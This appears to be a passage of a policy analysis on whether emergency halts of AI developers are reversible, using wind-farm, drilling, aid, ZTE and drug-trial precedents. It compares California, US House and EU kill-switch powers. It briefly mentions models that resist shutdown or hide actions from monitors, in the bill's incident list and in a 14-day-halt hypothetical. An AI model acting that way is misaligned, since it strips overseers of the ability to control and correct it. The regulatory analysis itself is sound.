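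On 22 December 2025 the department halted all five large wind farms then under construction. The Department of the Interior's *The Trump Administration Protects U.S. National Security by Pausing Offshore Wind Leases* (2025) described this as a pause to give officials time to look for ways to reduce the security risks. The orders were to last 90 days, according to Jones Day's *Offshore Wind Projects Find Success in U.S. Courts* (2026), but every developer won an injunction within six weeks. The last was Ørsted's Sunrise Wind, off New York. According to JURIST's *US judge allows wind-power project off New York coast to progress* (2026), Lamberth noted in that case that every court to consider the question had treated the loss of specialised ships as irreparable harm.

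The cost figures may be unreliable, because the developers were trying to convince judges that they faced serious harm. JURIST reports that Sunrise Wind claimed to be losing $2.5 million a day, while Offshore's *US district court judge rules that Sunrise Wind can resume construction* (2026) says the same ruling cited losses of more than $1 million. Revolution Wind's claim fell to $1.44 million a day for the second halt, according to McNulty (2026) in *Developer*. Less work remained by then, so both of the project's figures could be right.

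The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Offshore Wind Projects Report Progress After Resuming Offshore Work* reports that the suspension cost Dominion Energy, which is building a wind farm off Virginia, $228 million, or about $9 million for each of the 25 days before its injunction. Dominion gave this figure to investors, and a company can face lawsuits for misleading them. By contrast, Dominion expected each extra quarter at the end of construction to cost $150 million to $200 million, or about $2 million a day. A sudden stop may cost more per day because the company is still paying for idle ships and crews.

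The projects recovered physically. Revolution Wind and Vineyard Wind, another of the five, both reached full power in October 2026, according to WBUR's *A large offshore wind project in New England, Revolution Wind* (2026). Ørsted expects to finish Sunrise Wind in 2027, its target when the pause began. But the company wrote down its assets by 1.8 billion kroner (about $280 million) in the third quarter of 2025. Reuters' *Orsted’s massive US losses drag wind giant to Q3 net loss* reports that it blamed tariffs as well as the first Revolution Wind order.

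The longer-term harm fell on projects not yet started. Gallucci reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, once expected the United States to build 39 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2035 and now expects 5.9, roughly what was already complete or under construction at the start of 2025. The stop-work orders explain only part of that drop, because the administration had also suspended new approvals. Investors still have reason to expect more trouble, because in October 2026 the government asked Lamberth for permission to rescind its approval of Revolution Wind's construction plan, and the request was still pending in November, according to Moritz in *Offshore Revolution Wind development is now fully operational*.

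### Drilling rigs that left and jobs that stayed

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in American history. The Interior Department then suspended most new deepwater drilling for six months. The industry expected lasting damage. Offshore Engineer's *Deepwater drilling moratorium delivers a potentially lethal punch* reported a warning that rigs that left would not come back and a lobby group's forecast that more than 20,000 jobs would be lost.

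Most rigs stayed in the Gulf at first, and 41 of the 46 that had been there in April remained on 10 September, according to *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies. Their owners also kept most of their crews, because they expected the ban to end on time and skilled workers would be expensive to replace. The owners told the agencies that they could not keep this up through a longer moratorium.

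The department lifted the ban on 12 October, seven weeks early. But it issued no new permits until February 2011, according to the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources' *Louisiana Outer Continental Shelf Rig Count Hits Post-Moratorium High*, so the stoppage continued for many companies. Reuters' *FACTBOX-Deepwater rigs moved out of the Gulf of Mexico* (2011) lists eight rigs that had left or were about to leave by June 2011. Four of those moves came after the ban ended. One rig had already returned, and another was due back in October 2011.

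Recovery took far longer than the ban. Before the moratorium, about 42 rigs were drilling in federal waters off Louisiana, including shallow waters. The number fell as low as 11, averaged about 27 through 2011 and later reached 43, according to the Louisiana Department of Natural Resources. Offshore's *Gulf drilling rebounds to pre-Macondo levels* (2013) reports that permits were by then being issued as fast as before the spill. High oil prices helped draw newly built rigs to the Gulf, so the region could recover without getting back the rigs it had lost.

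The forecasts of job losses were mostly too high. An internal government estimate was 23,000, an industry association's was more than 30,000 and one investment manager's was nearly a million. The federal agencies' September report lowered the estimate to between 8,000 and 12,000 temporary losses, including about 2,000 of the 9,700 rig workers. Both the industry and the administration, which was defending its own ban, had an interest in the number. The president of an offshore industry association accused the administration of playing down the harm, according to MarineLink's *NOIA President Drilling Moratorium Job Losses*.

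*The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy, 2014) found no net job loss in the area most exposed to the ban. It compared employment in five Louisiana parishes that serve the drilling industry with employment in inland counties. After the spill and the moratorium, employment in the parishes rose by about 1.2 per cent, or some 3,000 jobs, relative to the inland counties, although in some versions of the analysis the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

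Aldy's figure combines the harm from the moratorium with the jobs that the clean-up created. BP, the oil company responsible for the well, spent over $8 billion on the response in three months, while the agencies estimated that spending on deepwater drilling fell by about $1 billion. An AI developer under an order could not expect a similar surge in spending nearby. Aldy also found mixed evidence of job losses among firms that support drilling.

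Individual companies could also fail without it showing in the regional figures. ATP Oil & Gas, a small producer, had spent more than $1 billion, mostly borrowed, preparing to produce oil from wells that it then could not drill. It filed for bankruptcy in August 2012 and blamed the moratorium, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Gulf of Mexico Operator ATP Oil & Gas Files for Bankruptcy*. Others doubted that explanation. Globes' *Isramco's Shimshon partner files for bankruptcy* (2012) reports that an oil executive said no other company was still blaming the moratorium two years later, and that an analyst counted 105 times when ATP had promised more than it delivered. A company formed to buy ATP's assets later went into liquidation too, which suggests that the assets were part of the problem. The moratorium may have bankrupted a company that was already weak.

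### An aid pause that most programmes did not survive

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in US foreign development aid so that officials could review it. Four days later the State Department told organisations to stop work they had already begun. Officials soon exempted life-saving aid, but many exempt groups still received no money because the government's payment system had largely stopped.

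Within days, Engage Men's Health, an HIV clinic in Johannesburg that relied on American money, had closed. Chemonics, one of the largest aid contractors, joined a lawsuit in which it said it was owed more than $100 million for earlier work and had sent home over half of its American staff. Like the wind developers, Chemonics was a litigant with reason to stress its losses. The inspector general of the aid agency USAID, a more independent source, reported in February that the disruption had put $489 million of food at risk of spoiling or being diverted.

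On 13 February a federal judge, Amir Ali, blocked the blanket freeze. He found that officials had not explained why reviewing the programmes required stopping all of them. On 26 February, thirty-seven days into the pause, the government cancelled thousands of awards individually. On 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that 83 per cent of USAID's programmes were over.

Closures after late February are therefore poor evidence about temporary stoppages, because most of the organisations had lost their funding permanently. The first five weeks, which are more useful, show that groups with few reserves can close long before a 90-day pause ends, particularly if the government that stops their work is also their main source of income. In March UN Women surveyed 411 women's organisations in crisis zones, and 47 per cent expected to close within six months if funding did not improve.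 The organisations may have overstated the risk to attract donors, and other countries' aid cuts may also have contributed to it.

During a training pause, an AI developer that sells mostly to businesses would not lose its income in this way, but one that depended on a single government contract might.

### ZTE's three months without American parts

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran. As part of a settlement, the US Commerce Department suspended a seven-year ban on exports to the company. The department activated the ban in mid-April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved. American firms could no longer sell chips or software to ZTE, and on 9 May the company announced that its main operations had stopped.

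The ban lasted about three months instead of seven years. Trump announced in May that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept an outside compliance team for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July.

Whether ZTE recovered depends on the measure. Its revenue fell from about 109 billion yuan in 2017 to 86 billion in 2018 and did not pass the 2017 level until 2021. It lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018, mostly because of the fine. Sales in its consumer business, mainly phones, fell further, from about 35 billion yuan in 2017 to 15 billion in 2019. Shoppers could easily buy another brand, while telecoms operators with ZTE equipment in their networks still needed its parts and engineers. The ban was probably not the only cause of the drop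 in consumer sales, since ZTE's phones had already been losing market share in China to domestic rivals.

The order stopped ZTE's suppliers from selling to it at any price, so money could not have kept the company running. A government could similarly stop an AI developer by forbidding cloud companies to serve it. The developer would lose its computing capacity and its sales at the same time, however much cash it had.

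### Drug trials on hold

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay or suspend a drug trial. The FDA has used holds for decades. Its rules require it to explain a hold in writing within 30 days, and to respond within 30 days once the company has answered every point. A hold has no maximum length, because a company may need months to gather the evidence. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA can declare the application inactive.

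*Investigational New Drug Applications* (2016), by the FDA scientists Lapteva and Pariser, reports that the agency put about 9 per cent of new applications on hold in the year studied. Nobody outside the FDA can reliably say what share of holds it eventually lifts or how long they usually last, because the agency keeps most applications confidential and private companies need not announce a hold. The known cases come mainly from publicly traded companies, which can raise money more easily than most small firms.

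Geron, a small Californian company with one drug in development, shows that a firm can survive a long hold. The FDA stopped the drug's trials in March 2014 over possible liver damage, and Geron's shares lost more than half their value. The agency lifted the hold in November, and within two weeks Johnson & Johnson agreed to help develop the drug. The FDA approved it in 2024. Geron was lucky to have raised about $100 million from investors only weeks before the hold.

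The FDA halted Solid Biosciences' trial of a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy in November 2019 and let it resume eleven months later. During the hold, the company laid off about a third of its staff. It survived but later set that therapy aside for a newer version. The side effects that led to the hold would have worried investors anyway, so the order did not cause all of the damage.

A short hold can also end too soon. In July 2016 the FDA stopped Juno Therapeutics' trial of a cancer treatment after patients died, then let it restart within a week once Juno had changed the accompanying chemotherapy. Two more patients died in November, and the next year Juno abandoned the treatment, which had been its leading product. Juno had another promising therapy, and its shareholders still did well when Celgene agreed in 2018 to buy the company for about $9 billion.

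These companies also had patents, which stop rivals from selling the same drug during a hold, although the patent term keeps running. AI developers lack this protection, so a rival can release a model of similar quality during a stoppage.

### When a stoppage becomes permanent

Five conditions help explain which companies and projects recovered, but the cases are too few and too different to show how much each one matters.

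Organizations with more cash relative to their fixed costs can survive longer stoppages. Ørsted could keep paying for idle ships partly because it was raising 60 billion kroner (about $9.4 billion) from shareholders in a sale announced before the Revolution Wind order. Aid groups with unpaid bills and few reserves had no comparable source of cash. By the earlier survival-time calculation, Anthropic could last more than two years without revenue, while the hypothetical small developer would run out of money in ninety days.

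**Dependence on one project.** Juno could withstand losing its leading treatment because it had another. A large AI developer has similar protection if the order covers only one of its models. Anthropic had this protection in June 2026, when customers could still use older versions of Claude. A developer loses it if the order covers all its models or all its computing capacity. A small developer with one model is closer to Solid Biosciences, and a competitor might also take its customers during the hold.

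**Assets that can leave.** Rig owners moved only a few rigs during the drilling ban, partly because they had to take them across an ocean and find new work for them. Noble accepted what Reuters called a "knock-down rate" of $290,000 a day to send one to Brazil. AI companies depend on assets that can move faster. A cloud supplier can give idle chips to another customer the same day if the contract allows it, and an engineer can join a rival within weeks. A large developer can keep more of its chips through long contracts and more of its engineers through valuable share awards. A small developer that rents its chips by the month could lose them before the order ends, although it would also stop paying for them.

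A temporary stoppage can make a company miss an opportunity that does not return. Revolution Wind's developers feared losing their ship and their contracts to sell power, but found enough ship time to finish. A large AI developer that misses a launch can usually try again with its next model a few months later, though it may have lost some customers for good. For a small developer, the missed opportunity is more likely to be a funding round that depends on finishing a model by a certain date. If investors fund a competitor instead, the small company may close before it can try again.

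**An uncertain end date.** Drilling companies kept their crews while they expected the ban to end within six months. Equinor, which had no date, was ready to abandon Empire Wind after little more than three weeks. A credible date would help a small AI developer most, because a lender could work out how much money the developer needed to survive until then. A large developer could manage without the loan, but the date would still help it decide whether to keep its chips and staff. The date has to be when work can restart. If a developer had to wait another four months after a thirty-day order for permission to resume, as the Gulf's drillers waited for permits, it would have to survive a five-month stoppage.

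## Who decides that an order is reversible

A company can plan around an order only if somebody judges how long the order can last before the damage becomes permanent. The two main American proposals of 2026 do not appear to give anyone that job, and neither does the European Union's AI Act, which is already law. All three focus on how officials establish the danger, and none requires them to estimate what an order would cost the company. No single body is well placed to make that estimate. Engineers can check within a day whether a training run can restart, but the economic damage depends on contracts that few outsiders have seen and on decisions that customers and staff have not yet made.

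### Three emergency powers

In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how the law could require a "kill switch" for AI. The idea came partly from a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and has no legal force. From 7 December, state legislators can introduce bills to carry it out. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with them, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

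Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form their AI legislation would take.

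Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can tell the developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

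| | California's recommendations | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | State officials | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The European Commission |
| On what evidence | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | An incident of a listed kind has happened | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Reversibility | Published accounts mention no test | No test, but the company must preserve the model's weights | No test |
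| How long the order lasts | Until the immediate danger has passed | No limit | No limit |
| Who reviews it | A court, while the order stays in force | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | The EU courts |
| Status | Not law | In committee | In force |

California's plan comes closest to limiting lasting damage. According to UA.News, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state could step in when a developer refused to contain a system, so the company would get the first chance to act. Developers would work with their cloud suppliers to prepare containment plans that included ways to stop training, and independent specialists would test the plans. A company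 that had rehearsed stopping a training run would be more likely to save a good checkpoint.

The least restrictive measure may not be the most reversible. Suppose officials could remove a dangerous skill either by making a company delete one unreleased model or by halting all the company's services for a week. The deletion would interfere less with the business, but nobody could undo it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu posted, would let the Secretary act only after a "covered incident", in which a model interferes with its own shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count. The bill would therefore probably not have covered the Fable 5 jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers found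 before anyone reported serious harm. The sponsors describe the bill more broadly in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), which refers to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm.

The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, a standard that does not include the damage to the company. The bill protects some fragile companies because it covers only those that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The hypothetical small developer, which earns $1 million a day, would fall below that threshold, although the department could change the definition by rule.

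The duty to preserve a model's weights would make an order against a finished model technically reversible. It would not fully protect a training run, which needs a complete checkpoint to resume. It is also unclear whether the bill covers training, since the actions it lists are stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. So this first review, by the same department that issued the order, could take a week. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit appeals court within 60 days, and by the end of that period it would know much more about its losses.

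The EU text is vaguer about evidence. Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce that risk, but sets no such condition for withdrawing the model. A developer would normally get at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure, unless the matter was urgent. It could then ask the EU's General Court to annul or suspend the measure. The power concerns the European market, so a company could keep selling elsewhere. The article does not mention halting a training run.

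The Commission would often learn of a danger from developers' incident reports. It has published guidelines on how it interprets the Act, and many developers follow a voluntary code of practice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither document binds companies or courts, so a developer could dispute whether it had to report.

### What each possible certifier knows and wants

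| Certifier | Strongest evidence | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Official who issues the order | The warning, including secret intelligence | Wants to justify acting |
| Separate technical agency | Checkpoints, clusters and model behaviour | Knows little about contracts and investors |
| Court | Sworn evidence from both sides | Hears the case late |
| Independent auditor | Company records and systems | Wants to be hired again |
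| The company | Nearly everything about its own finances and systems | Wants the order lifted, or compensation |

The official issuing the order has the clearest conflict of interest, because she needs less evidence if she calls it reversible. She is also likely to fear failing to prevent a disaster more than harming a company. Everyone will know whom to blame if she does nothing and a disaster follows, but few people will connect her order with the customers a company loses over the next two years.

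A technical agency could correct the Secretary only if it did not work for her. Under the Kill Switch Act, she would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, so the same chain of command would assess the danger and order the response. California has tried a more independent arrangement for a related decision. In March 2026, the California Governor's Office (2026) ordered the state's chief information security officer to review new federal designations of companies as supply-chain risks. If he finds one improper, state departments can keep buying from the company. He can disagree with the Pentagon because he does not answer to it, but he cannot lift the designation.

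Agencies would still need better economic data. Large developers already send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Those summaries help an official judge the danger, but they don't cover financial questions such as whether a lender can recall a loan next week.

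A judge has no stake in the outcome and can put witnesses under oath. But in the wind-farm, foreign-aid and Anthropic cases, courts blocked the government's action at least three weeks after it was taken, by which time a 14-day order would have expired. Judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, but they would be relying on much the same hastily gathered evidence as the official. Many are also reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

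Auditors could work faster if they already knew the company, but they depend on its goodwill. Rif Saurous, who works at the safety evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reports. California's report therefore recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recent state laws that prepare for this, one creating a framework for independent verifiers and the other a register of AI auditors.

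Signatories to the voluntary White House accord instead agreed to hire their own external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors will monitor model safety, which doesn't qualify them to judge a company's loans. Auditors assigned by the state could still be biased, because they may hesitate to tell the officials they rely on for work that an order will do permanent harm.

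The company knows when it last saved a checkpoint, how much cash it has and which contracts are about to expire. Its statements would be more reliable if an executive were held responsible for them. From April 2028, executives of some businesses in California will have to certify privacy assessments and cybersecurity audits under penalty of perjury, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Two Certifications, Two Signatures* (2026). A similar rule could deter a finance chief from misstating a cash balance, but it would do little to deter an exaggerated forecast, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the finance chief did not believe it.

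A certifier should not split the difference between the two sides. Suppose the true lasting loss is $200 million, officials claim $50 million and the company claims $600 million. The midpoint is $325 million, and the company can raise it to $525 million by claiming $1 billion. Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses to settle salaries, reduces the incentive to exaggerate because the arbitrator must choose one side's figure, and an extreme claim will probably lose. The method works only if the arbitrator has enough independent evidence to tell which figure is closer.

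### Legal tests that a certifier could borrow

Courts could decide whether an order is reversible by using the irreparable-harm test, which Anthropic had to meet when it asked American courts to block the Pentagon's measures before a full trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a possibility of such harm was not enough. It also ruled that the Navy's need for realistic sonar training outweighed any harm to whales, so a company that proves an order will do irreparable harm can still lose if the court gives more weight to the government's needs.

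Courts usually don't treat financial losses as irreparable, because a court can award money later. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit made an exception for losses that threaten the existence of the business. Some courts also treat losses as irreparable when a company could survive them but cannot recover the money from the government, as two courts did in the Anthropic litigation.

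This makes the American test a poor measure of economic reversibility. If Congress promised to compensate companies for mistaken orders, many losses would no longer count as irreparable, even if the orders hurt sales just as much. Compensation would restore a company's cash, but not its staff or its place in the market.

A company that asks an EU court to suspend a measure must show serious and irreparable damage. Financial loss normally qualifies only if it would threaten the company's survival before the final judgment, though a major and irreversible loss of market share can also count. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (1999), the president of what is now the General Court applied these rules to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed and refused to suspend it. The court can also consider the wealth of the group that owns the company, so a subsidiary with a rich parent would find it hard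 to show that its survival was at risk.

The difference matters most for a large company. The table applies both tests, and the 5 per cent margin from the first section, to ninety days without service. The Anthropic figure assumes the company would otherwise have kept about $250 billion in cash, roughly its September balance plus the money it raised in November.

| Test | Anthropic | Small developer with six months' cash |
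|---|---|---|
| US irreparable harm | Probably met, because it could not recover lost sales from the government | Met, because it would run out of cash |
| EU threat to survival | Probably not met | Met |
| No more than 5 per cent less cash a year later | Fails, with a shortfall of about 7 per cent | Fails |

All three tests protect small developers. But under the EU test, officials could repeatedly issue orders that cost a rich company billions of dollars in sales and still call each one reversible.

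The burden of proof also differs between a lawsuit and a certification. In court, the company must show that harm is likely, so it loses if the evidence is missing. Under a certification rule, officials would have to show that lasting damage was unlikely before using the fast procedure, so missing evidence would count against the order. A certifier that borrowed a court's definition of irreparable harm would also need to reverse the burden.

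The U.S. National Environmental Policy Act offers a different model. It requires federal agencies to list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of federal resources before they approve a project with major environmental effects. Similar wording for AI orders would have to cover private resources too, such as a company's chips and contracts. An agency that has listed the losses can still approve the project, since the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the act prescribes a procedure and not a result. Environmental reviews can take years, but an official could fill in a one-page list of likely permanent losses in an hour. The list would at least require her to estimate L before applying the threshold L/D.

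In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a federal appeals court found that selling oil leases could be an irreversible commitment, even before anyone drilled, if the government gave up the right to forbid activity that would disturb the land. A certifier could likewise look for the point when a company can no longer prevent a later loss. If a developer gives ninety days' notice on day ten that it is giving up its chips, the permanent damage may begin that day, even though the chips stay in place until the notice period ends.

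### Certifying a 14-day halt

Suppose officials receive a report that an unfinished model at the small developer has learned to hide its actions from monitors. They order the company to halt that training run for 14 days. Its existing model stays on sale. The company has enough cash for six months and planned to finish the new model on day 150, leaving 30 days to raise money.

| Question | Data needed | Who can answer | Within 24 hours? |
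|---|---|---|---|
| Can the run restart? | A complete checkpoint | Company engineers, with a technical agency checking | Yes |
| Will the saved files survive? | Storage settings and the location of a second copy | The same people | Yes |
| Will the chips still be available? | The computing contract and the supplier's plans | Company lawyers and the supplier | The contract terms, yes |
| Will the delay trigger a default or end a funding offer? | Loan and investment contracts, and the cash balance | The finance chief, with an auditor checking | Yes, if the company has a current list |
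| Will customers leave? | Usage and renewals | Nobody yet | No |
| Will staff leave? | Resignations | Nobody yet | No |

In the first hour, engineers could save a checkpoint and switch off automatic deletion. Checking that the checkpoint works is harder. They can confirm that the copy matches the original by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the contents of each file, but two identical copies could both be incomplete. Loading the checkpoint and running a few training steps would be better proof. If officials fear the model itself, they may allow this test only on chips with no outside connection, or decide it is too risky and rely on weaker evidence to certify that training can restart.

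The auditor would spend the day on contracts, which is feasible only if the company has already listed its notice periods, loan conditions and funding deadlines. The company could file that list every three months with its risk summary, before it knew of any order. The auditor could then compare the list with what the company had told its lenders, which would make it harder for the company to exaggerate.

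The official might not have a full incident report by then. New York's RAISE Act, for example, allows 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's report proposes 48 hours for critical incidents and 24 when a catastrophe is imminent.

By the end of the first day, the certifier could work out the main financial effects. The halt would waste about $12 million of computing, but the company's cash would fall no faster than before. The delay is the greater danger, because the model would be ready on day 164 instead of day 150, leaving the company 16 days to raise money instead of 30. A second 14-day halt would leave only two days.

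For a company's overall growth, the delay formula from the first section gives a rough upper limit. If a company doubles in size every T days and the law allows a shortfall of e, the longest tolerable setback is

d = T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − e)).

With a 5 per cent margin, a company that doubles every year could lose 27 days of growth, but one that doubles every 120 days could lose only nine. A 14-day setback would leave the first company 2.6 per cent smaller and the second 7.8 per cent smaller. These figures assume the whole business loses 14 days of growth. This order stops one run and doesn't affect sales, so the actual shortfall should be smaller, unless the delay causes a default or makes the company lose its chips.

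A cautious certifier could therefore approve the halt for only 14 days, finding it technically reversible and probably economically reversible. The certificate would require the company to keep two copies of the checkpoint. It would forbid officials to renew the order without a new finding, because the funding plan could not cover another two weeks.

Answering the remaining questions requires real data. Ninety days after the halt, an auditor could count the customers who left and check whether investors changed their terms. Staff losses might take a year or two to appear, as they did after the 2013 government shutdown. These findings would come too late to guide the order, but they would show whether certifiers tended to underestimate the damage. The government could also use them to decide the company's compensation.

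### Case-by-case rulings or a list approved in advance

Officials could avoid most of this work in an emergency by choosing from a list of actions that experts had already judged reversible. The Kill Switch Act contains the beginnings of such a list, since it would require the department to consider graduated measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. But the bill would match these measures to the severity and immediacy of the risk, not to how easily a company could recover from them. Slowing a service for six months could drive away more customers than shutting it down for two days.

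A list designed around reversibility might look like this:

| Action | Conditions | Longest period without a separate ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Block a suspect model's internet access | Customers, backups and maintenance stay connected | 14 days |
| Pause one training run | Two complete checkpoints and no automatic deletion | 14 days |
| Move customers to an earlier model | The earlier model is already in service | 7 days |
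| Isolate a cluster or stop all service | Existing files preserved | 48 hours |
| Delete weights or checkpoints | None sufficient | Never |

The seven-day limit is shorter than the nine days that a company doubling every 120 days could lose. The 48 hours are a compromise, because even a brief loss of service can hurt customers, but officials may need time to find out which links are safe.

A list is quicker to use and harder to adjust to suit a particular order. Investors and suppliers could also read it in advance, which would help them judge how much a future order might cost. But a list would treat companies alike even when their circumstances differ. A two-week pause in one training run would barely affect Anthropic, while another developer might have a funding offer that expires on day ten.

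Whether a case-by-case ruling is worth the wait depends on how much harm could happen in the meantime. Suppose a list is wrong about 10 per cent of orders, individual rulings are wrong about 4 per cent, and each error costs $500 million. Individual rulings then save an average of $30 million per order. Suppose also that a ruling takes one day, and that the danger has a 1 per cent chance of being real and would do $10 billion of harm if it were. If half of that harm would happen during the one-day wait, waiting costs $50 million on average and the list is better. If only a tenth would, waiting costs $10 million on average and the ruling is better.

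These advantages suggest using a list for the first response and individual rulings for anything longer or more severe. A company could object at once if it had filed evidence of an unusual deadline, and officials could then shorten the order or help the company get an extension from its lender.

A list of permitted actions, agreed in advance, would not settle when officials should take them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Even if a particular pause were listed as safe, officials would still have to decide whether the warning justified it.

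The list would also need rules for restarting. California regulators have proposed a "traffic light" system for sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. After a red signal for earthquake risk, the operator would have to stop injecting immediately and could resume only with the regulator's approval, according to Hunton's *California Proposed Rules Would Add New Regulatory Layer to CCUS Projects*. If an AI list copied that design, a 14-day pause could last longer if officials were slow to approve the restart. A safer rule would let the run resume automatically on day 15 unless officials obtained a new ruling based on new evidence.

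## How the label "reversible" can be misused

Officials can stretch the label "reversible" to get around limits on temporary orders. For example, an automatic restart on day 15 does not protect a company if officials can issue a new 14-day order the same day. Companies can resist the label by claiming that any order would ruin them. Most misuses of the label can also happen by mistake, and in several documented cases nobody has shown whether the misuse was deliberate.

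### Renewing short orders

An official could issue an order for the longest period the law allows. Just before it expires, she could find that the danger remains and issue another. Each order would be within the legal limit, but together they could keep the company shut for a year.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten days. From April 1975 it issued 37 consecutive suspension orders against Canadian Javelin, and trading did not resume until May 1976. Samuel Sloan, a shareholder, sued. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could suspend trading for only one ten-day period on a "single set of circumstances", however often it reconsidered the need for one. Justice William Brennan noted that the SEC had kept another suspension going for 13 years.

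The SEC may have sincerely believed it had this power. It had read the law that way since 1944 and had told Congress so in 1963. Justice Harry Blackmun of the U.S. Supreme Court was less sure than his colleagues that Congress had ruled out all renewals.

A cap on the total days for each danger would block this method, but it could force officials to stop before they finished investigating. It would also start arguments about what counts as a new danger. The SEC offered three reasons for its second series of orders against Canadian Javelin. The court doubted that these reasons were independent, and pointed out that even three good reasons would leave 34 orders unexplained.

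### Narrow wording with wide effects

An order may name only a small group but affect every customer, because the company has no way to separate that group from everyone else. The June order, for example, named only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access to the models. Anyone who judged the order by its wording would have thought that American customers could keep using them.

The officials may not have understood when they signed the order that it would take Fable 5 offline worldwide. They knew within hours, because Anthropic announced it, yet the model stayed offline for more than two weeks. They may have thought the danger justified a worldwide shutdown, so the delay does not prove that they wanted one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that cutting off everyone may also have served a political purpose, but it does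 not show that Anthropic had a narrower option.

An effects test would block this method. Officials would have to classify an order by what the company must do to obey it before the deadline, and an outside engineer would check whether the company could do less. The check would take hours that officials may not have. The test would also favour companies that cannot tell their users apart, and telling them apart means collecting more personal data. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this data, an identical order might affect only foreign users.

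### Calling an order interim

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law for challenging federal agencies, courts generally review only final actions. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that a final action must complete the agency's decision-making, not be merely tentative, and must settle rights or duties or have other legal consequences. An official can therefore call an order interim, promise a fuller decision later and argue that the court should wait, while the affected company keeps losing money.

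The Environmental Protection Agency similarly argued in 2017 that a court could not review its ninety-day suspension of parts of a methane rule it was reconsidering. In *Clean Air Council v. Pruitt*, the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument by two votes to one, because the suspension had already changed what oil and gas companies had to do. An AI developer under a temporary stop order could make the same point, but it might have to spend the first weeks of the order arguing about whether the court could hear the case.

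Officials can also withdraw an order before a court rules. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

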